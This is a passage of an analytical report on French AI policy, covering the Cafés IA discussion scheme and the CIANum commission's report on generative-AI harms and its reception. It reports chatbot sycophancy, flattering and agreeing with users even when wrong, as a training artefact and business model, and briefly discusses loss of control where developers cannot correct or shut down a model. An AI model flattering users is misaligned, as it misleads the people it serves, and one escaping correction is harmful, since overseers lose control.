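Some hosts found the division of roles unclear and complained that some facilitators were poorly trained or partial. The 17-hour course partly addresses the complaint about training, at least for the advisers who take it, but partiality is harder to prevent. The ANCT describes an online map where hosts list themselves and their events. The map helps people find a session but doesn't show how well or how fairly the host will run it.

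The Cafés IA could also be regarded as a way of promoting AI. The government's AI plan, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), came out the day before the CNNum held the debate that became *IA : la voie citoyenne*. In the plan's foreword, Prime Minister François Bayrou wrote that everyone must "tame" AI. He presented the Cafés IA as part of that effort, within a new phase of national strategy intended to spread AI more widely through society. The labour ministry is more direct in its part of the plan. It wants companies to get the most out of AI, and sees dialogue between employers and workers as a means to "rapid and massive" uptake.

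Bayrou also wrote that people's fears and reluctance were legitimate, that the French themselves must find the answers, and that AI should not be a subject only for specialists. But the same document announces that the government will remove data centres from the remit of the Commission nationale du débat public, the body that organises public debates on major building projects. This is the plan's best evidence for the sceptics, because the government is encouraging people to discuss AI in a library, where the discussion has no consequences, while removing a formal opportunity to discuss a data centre planned for their own town, where debate could delay the project.

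Microsoft's support for training places raises a similar concern, since the company sells AI products. But the support covered only 100 places, and there is no sign that it influenced the course.

The method doesn't look like promotion of AI. The Mallette uses cards and a board, so nobody has to open a chatbot, and the debate on recruitment could well end with the whole group opposing the software. The website's teaching materials also come from bodies with different interests, including France Num, which encourages small businesses to adopt digital tools, and Ademe, the environment agency.

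However, the emphasis may be shifting towards practical use. In February 2026 the ANCT added a second state-funded course, "Accompagner ses publics à l'usage de l'IA", on helping people to use AI, with nearly 25 sessions planned for the first half of the year. Advisers try out tools that generate text, images, video and presentations, and practise helping others with them. The agency says it wants people to take up AI in a critical and informed way, and advisers need these skills to answer the questions they get. But advisers who have many people waiting for help with a chatbot will find it difficult to set aside two hours to discuss whether to use one.

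### Who runs the scheme now

The Cafés IA stayed with Babinet and his government mission, the Mission Café IA, rather than passing to the CIANum. In May 2026 Bayes Impact, a non-profit on whose board he sits, still listed him as the mission's president and described the mission as part of the national AI plan. The mission runs the map of hosts and events, while the ANCT looks after the conseillers numériques and distributes the kits.

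This arrangement gives the Cafés IA a leader who knows them well and has no other council business. It also separates them from the body that advises the government. The CNNum could, at least in principle, include in its next report a worry it had heard in many towns, whereas the CIANum would have to ask another team what people say in the cafés.

The scheme also depends on conseillers numériques (digital advisers), whose jobs may not last. An April 2025 CNNum report on these advisers and the spread of the Cafés IA called them "mainteneurs du monde moderne" (maintainers of the modern world). Many of them work on fixed-term contracts. According to the deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale, a first group of contracts ended in 2023, a second was due to end in 2025, and a third will end in 2027. When a trained adviser leaves, the local library or town hall loses the person who knew how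 to run the discussion, even if it keeps the Mallette.

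## What does the CIANum recommend on generative AI, and how was it received?

The CIANum's main recommendation on generative AI is to require consumer products such as ChatGPT and Gemini to pass an independent assessment before companies may offer them in France. It appears in *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protect without preventing"), the report that a commission of nine CIANum experts gave to President Macron on 10 November 2026. The report also recommends limits on flattering and humanlike chatbots, stronger protection for minors, and access to company data for researchers. None of its 18 recommendations has legal force, and the government announced no decision on them when it received the report.

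Unlike the CNNum, which had relied on public debate, the commission mostly proposes new duties for companies, because it thinks neither users nor the people around them should bear the burden of protection.

### The commission

Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, asked the CIANum on 20 February 2026 to set up the commission. She wanted it to continue Macron's discussion of what digital technology does to democracy, with particular attention to minors. Two of the three co-chairs, Raphaël Gaillard and the addiction specialist Amine Benyamina, are psychiatrists. The third, Serena Villata, is an AI researcher and council member. The other six members were a neuropsychologist, an economist, two law professors, the co-director of the digital exclusion charity Emmaüs Connect, and a co-founder of AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms.

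They held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, regulators, child-protection associations and others. According to *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (Bada, 2026), the minister had asked for conclusions by May, so the 177-page document was six months late.

### Cognitive debt, and the 55% figure

The commission's argument starts with a growing "cognitive debt": people who let an AI think, write and decide for them gradually lose their ability to do so, or never acquire it. Gaillard stressed the failure to acquire skills in an interview with AFP, which appears in Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). He sees a problem for everyone, but most of all for the young. A twelve-year-old who lets a chatbot draft a letter may never learn to write one, while a fifty-year-old already knows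 how. The commission accepts that the same tools can help pupils, depending on their design and on how adults supervise their use.

As evidence, the CIANum writes in its summary that using chatbots for writing would reduce "cognitive amplitude" by 55%, according to MIT researchers. This almost certainly refers to *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Its subtitle contains the phrase "cognitive debt".

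Kosmyna's team recruited 54 people from universities around Boston and divided them into three groups, which wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Everyone wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, roughly how strongly activity in one area of the brain influences activity in another. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the unaided group. The 55% appears to be the largest gap the team found between those two groups, not an average.

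The study therefore doesn't support the council's sentence. The researchers measured brain activity during a task, and we would expect people who get help with a task to work less hard at it. Somebody adding up a bill with a calculator would probably show less activity too, without having lost the ability to add. Two other results are closer to the commission's concern. Most of the ChatGPT group struggled to quote from the essay they had just written, which suggests they had learned little from it. In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT had to write without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practised unaided. But only 18 people took part in that session, including those who were using ChatGPT for the first time. These results justify a larger and longer study, but they are far from enough to quantify lost ability.

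The worry may still be justified. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety research has mostly dealt with hate speech, harmful content, dangerous information and malicious users, and has overlooked deskilling and addiction. If they are right, the evidence is thin partly because few researchers have looked for it.

### Flattery, attachment and abuse

The commission's second concern is emotional dependence, which it traces to two features of chatbots. One is sycophancy ("flagornerie"), the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The other is humanlike design, because a chatbot that writes "I", apologises and sounds enthusiastic is easy to treat as a person. Gaillard described a system that is always available and exists only to keep people online, and he fears that the relationship could replace human company. The risk is greatest with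 AI companions, which companies sell as friends or partners. Part of the report also covers toys with built-in AI.

Lui Magazine's *Édito IA : la flatterie des chatbots, un modèle d'affaires* (2026) goes further and treats flattery as a business model, because a service is worth more to its owner when people use it for longer. Training can also make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone intending it, because developers rely partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because users complained that it was too flattering. Companies have a reason to correct flattery that annoys customers, but much less reason to correct the milder kind that customers enjoy.

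The council adds that 92% of adolescents admit to spending more time on these tools than they would like. Its summary includes neither the survey question nor the sample, so this high figure is hard to interpret. It might come from a survey of heavy users.

The evidence of harm is more direct for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. Generative AI has made them cheap and quick to produce. Women and girls are the main victims of sexual deepfakes, and the commission also covers impersonation, fraud and synthetic images of child abuse. The victims have usually not chosen to use AI, so advice about sensible use would not protect them.

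### From individual harm to an "economy of cognition"

The commission then argues that these individual weaknesses together create a problem for society. Language models can reproduce stereotypes and lead to discrimination, and they may favour dominant languages and cultures. People increasingly get their information from AI, whose answers can be wrong and very persuasive. The council says that 16% of French people used generative AI to refine their choice in the 2026 municipal elections, and the commission asks whether citizens are beginning to delegate their vote. Asking a chatbot to compare two candidates' housing policies is hardly delegation, but it would become a serious problem if many people asked the same few chatbots and these leaned the same way.

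The council writes that 73% of French people now use generative AI to get information. This is difficult to reconcile with the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), which gives 33 million users at the start of the year, just under half the population. Both figures could be right if the survey counted AI summaries in search engines or questioned only people who already used AI; otherwise, the 73% is too high.

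Finally, the commission expects AI companies to move from the attention economy, in which social networks keep people looking at a screen and sell advertisers access to them, to an "economy of cognition". Vie publique's *IA générative : quelles vulnérabilités individuelles et collectives ?* (2026) explains that they would then make money from users' emotions and psychological profiles. A social network can record that somebody lingered on a holiday advert, but the same person may have told a chatbot that they have just separated, sleep badly and are afraid of being alone. A company could use that to choose what to sell them and when.

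This is a forecast, and the commission itself describes the business models of generative AI as still developing and advertising as something to watch. But it makes sense to write rules on hidden advertising before companies depend on the income. This may be the most useful part of the report, since it doesn't rely on proving that chatbots damage the brain.

### The main recommendations

| Measure | Who would have to act |
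|---|---|
| Assessment of consumer systems before and after release | Independent assessors from several disciplines |
| Limits on sycophancy and humanlike design | Companies, when they design a product |
| Access to data on training, use and revenue | Companies, for public authorities and accredited researchers |
| Blocking of dangerous requests and stronger filtering for minors | Companies |
| Protocol for information crises | Several ministries together |
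| AI education from an early age | The state |
| Tougher action against sexual deepfakes and synthetic child abuse images | Lawmakers, police and courts |

The assessment is ex ante, so a company would have to pass it before selling or offering its product, and keep satisfying the assessors to stay on the market. Benyamina compares this to the authorisation that a medicine needs. As with a medicine, the company would have to show that its product is acceptable, rather than leaving others to prove harm. But a chatbot is otherwise a poor match for a drug, because a drug has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, while companies change their chatbots every few weeks and people use them for almost anything.

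How well the assessment worked would depend on the harm. Sycophancy is fairly easy to test before release. Assessors can ask the same question several times, claiming a different opinion each time, and see whether the answer follows the opinion. Cognitive debt would take years to appear, if it appears at all, and no laboratory test could rule it out, so the checks after release and the access to data matter more there. Companies hold the records of how long people talk to a chatbot and what they talk about, so outside researchers can't measure dependence properly without their cooperation. These records are extremely private, and accredited researchers would need strict rules for handling them.

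On design, the commission wants companies to switch off by default features that make chatbots seem too human, and to make it clearer that the user is talking to a machine. Companies would also have to flag content that influences an answer for commercial reasons, and let users see what the system has inferred about them. An adult who wanted a chattier companion could presumably switch the features back on, which fits the report's title. But it isn't clear how strict the limits should be. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) describes limits on "excessive" flattery and humanlike design, whereas CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with Villata, introduces the report as a call to remove all emotional bias. A chatbot could comfort a grieving user under the first version, but perhaps not under the second.

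The crisis protocol would let ministries detect and respond very quickly to AI-generated manipulation, such as a fake recording of a candidate two days before a vote. Speed is essential in such a case, but it is also risky because ministers belong to a party and may be candidates themselves. It would be safer for an independent body to decide what counts as a crisis.

The assessment would leave out professional tools, even though companies often sell the same model to consumers and businesses, and an office worker can lose skills as easily as a student. But the exemption avoids delaying products for French firms, and the experts insisted they did not want to hold back the French or European economy.

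The report also does not seem to deal with loss of control over advanced AI, where developers can no longer correct or shut down a system. No heading in its chapters on individual and social harms mentions the subject, and "autonomy" there refers to people's ability to think and decide for themselves. This follows from the minister's request, which concerned the public's use of generative AI. The government treated safety separately, and the Élysée published a "Paris Call" on the security of AI the day before Macron received the report. Still, if France set up a body to assess models mainly for dependence and flattery, a highly capable model with modest, unflattering responses could pass even if its developers could not control it.

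### Could France impose the assessment alone?

France probably could not adopt the measures in the form the commission proposes. The European AI regulation sets common rules so that companies can sell AI products throughout the single market. Its first recital rules out national restrictions on marketing AI systems unless the regulation expressly allows them, and a French licence for every consumer chatbot would be such a restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought against Austria's regulator, that a member state cannot impose general obligations on online services based in another, and many large technology companies run their European business from Ireland. France has more freedom over education, its own crisis planning and criminal law. Lui Magazine also notes that some of the proposals depend on European coordination.

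France could instead ask for a change to the European rules. Every year, the European Commission has to consider whether to amend the AI regulation's lists of high-risk systems and banned practices. If consumer chatbots were added to the high-risk list, companies would have to assess them before release. But the regulation lets companies do most of these assessments themselves, so France would also have to argue for independent assessors.

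A second European law, the Digital Services Act, already covers some of the same issues. *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply with the extra duties. Services in this class must assess the risks they create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and give approved researchers access to some data. They don't need permission to launch, and requiring it is the main thing the French commission would add.

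### Reactions

Macron's position on children was already stricter than the commission's. In an interview the day before he received the report, he called for a ban on AI wherever it puts them at risk, while the commission preferred filters and a high level of protection. Gaillard pressed him to make decisions, warning that France would otherwise suffer the consequences. Bada found that the government had decided nothing as of 12 November. With a presidential election due in spring 2027, Macron has little time to get a law through Parliament and even less to change a European one.

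The Élysée also seems to have misread one of the figures when it announced that a quarter of French people had fears about generative AI. According to the council's summary, 25% of users and 75% of non-users remain distrustful. Since roughly half the population uses the technology, about half of all French people would be distrustful.

Digital companies would probably object that a compulsory assessment could lead to some AI models being withdrawn from France. They gave the same warning that week about a copyright bill by the senator Laure Darcos, although Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA*, points out that they gave no examples. The warning would be more justified for a compulsory assessment, because a small developer might decide that France was not worth the expense. OpenAI and Google would be less likely to give up a country with 33 million users.

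The press was mostly sympathetic. Several outlets drew on the same AFP interview with Gaillard, so the amount of coverage is weak evidence of independent agreement. The CNRS, Villata's employer, published the interview with her. Bada was more careful than most and reported the claims about information and persuasion in the conditional, including the claim that AI-generated content is 50% more persuasive than a press article.

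### The consultation, the notes and "Les Interprètes"

Some members of the public had asked for something similar in the CIANum's online consultation the previous winter. A woman from Haute-Garonne proposed an independent body that would assess how dangerous models are and ban the dangerous ones. Her proposal was broader than the commission's because it wasn't limited to consumer products. Other participants wanted a moratorium on generative AI, and some feared for the survival of humanity.

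Most participants had mixed feelings. According to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, 60% associated digital technology and AI with curiosity and 50% with anxiety (they could choose several answers). Younger people were more worried, with 61% of those aged 18 to 25 choosing anxiety, compared with 45% of those over 65. Asked what the state should do above all, 58% chose training the public and 54% chose tougher penalties for companies that break the rules, while only 3% wanted to leave companies to regulate themselves. Managers were overrepresented among the participants, but this is unlikely to explain so wide a margin. Officials used the state's own AI assistant to find recurring themes in the written comments, then checked the results themselves.

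The CIANum has also published shorter notes, including *IA & cybersécurité* in April 2026, after Anthropic's announcements about Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The council thinks it may be naive to expect such models to make software safer by helping developers find and repair flaws before attackers do. Many organisations already can't keep up with updates, and in industrial computing some have no regular system for installing them. Each published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI helps them exploit it before slower organisations have installed the update. The council's reasoning implies that a hospital or a factory could become less safe as software in general improves.

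A CIANum note describes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as an evolution of existing software and infrastructure rather than a single technological break. The note is the first in a series on questions such as who is liable for an agent's mistakes and whether agents will replace human work. Its description may be technically accurate but too reassuring, because gradual improvement can change a job suddenly once an agent becomes reliable enough to do it.

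In November 2026 the council turned to copyright and licensing, as deputies prepared to examine the Darcos bill on 19 November. In the version Darcos introduced, courts would presume that an AI company had used a protected work if there were signs of it, and the company would have to prove otherwise. Authors currently have great difficulty proving such use because they can't see the training data. The council's series "Les Interprètes" ("the interpreters") takes a more literary approach to AI. In one piece, the writer Adeline Baldacchino interprets "La tendresse des machines" ("the tenderness of machines").
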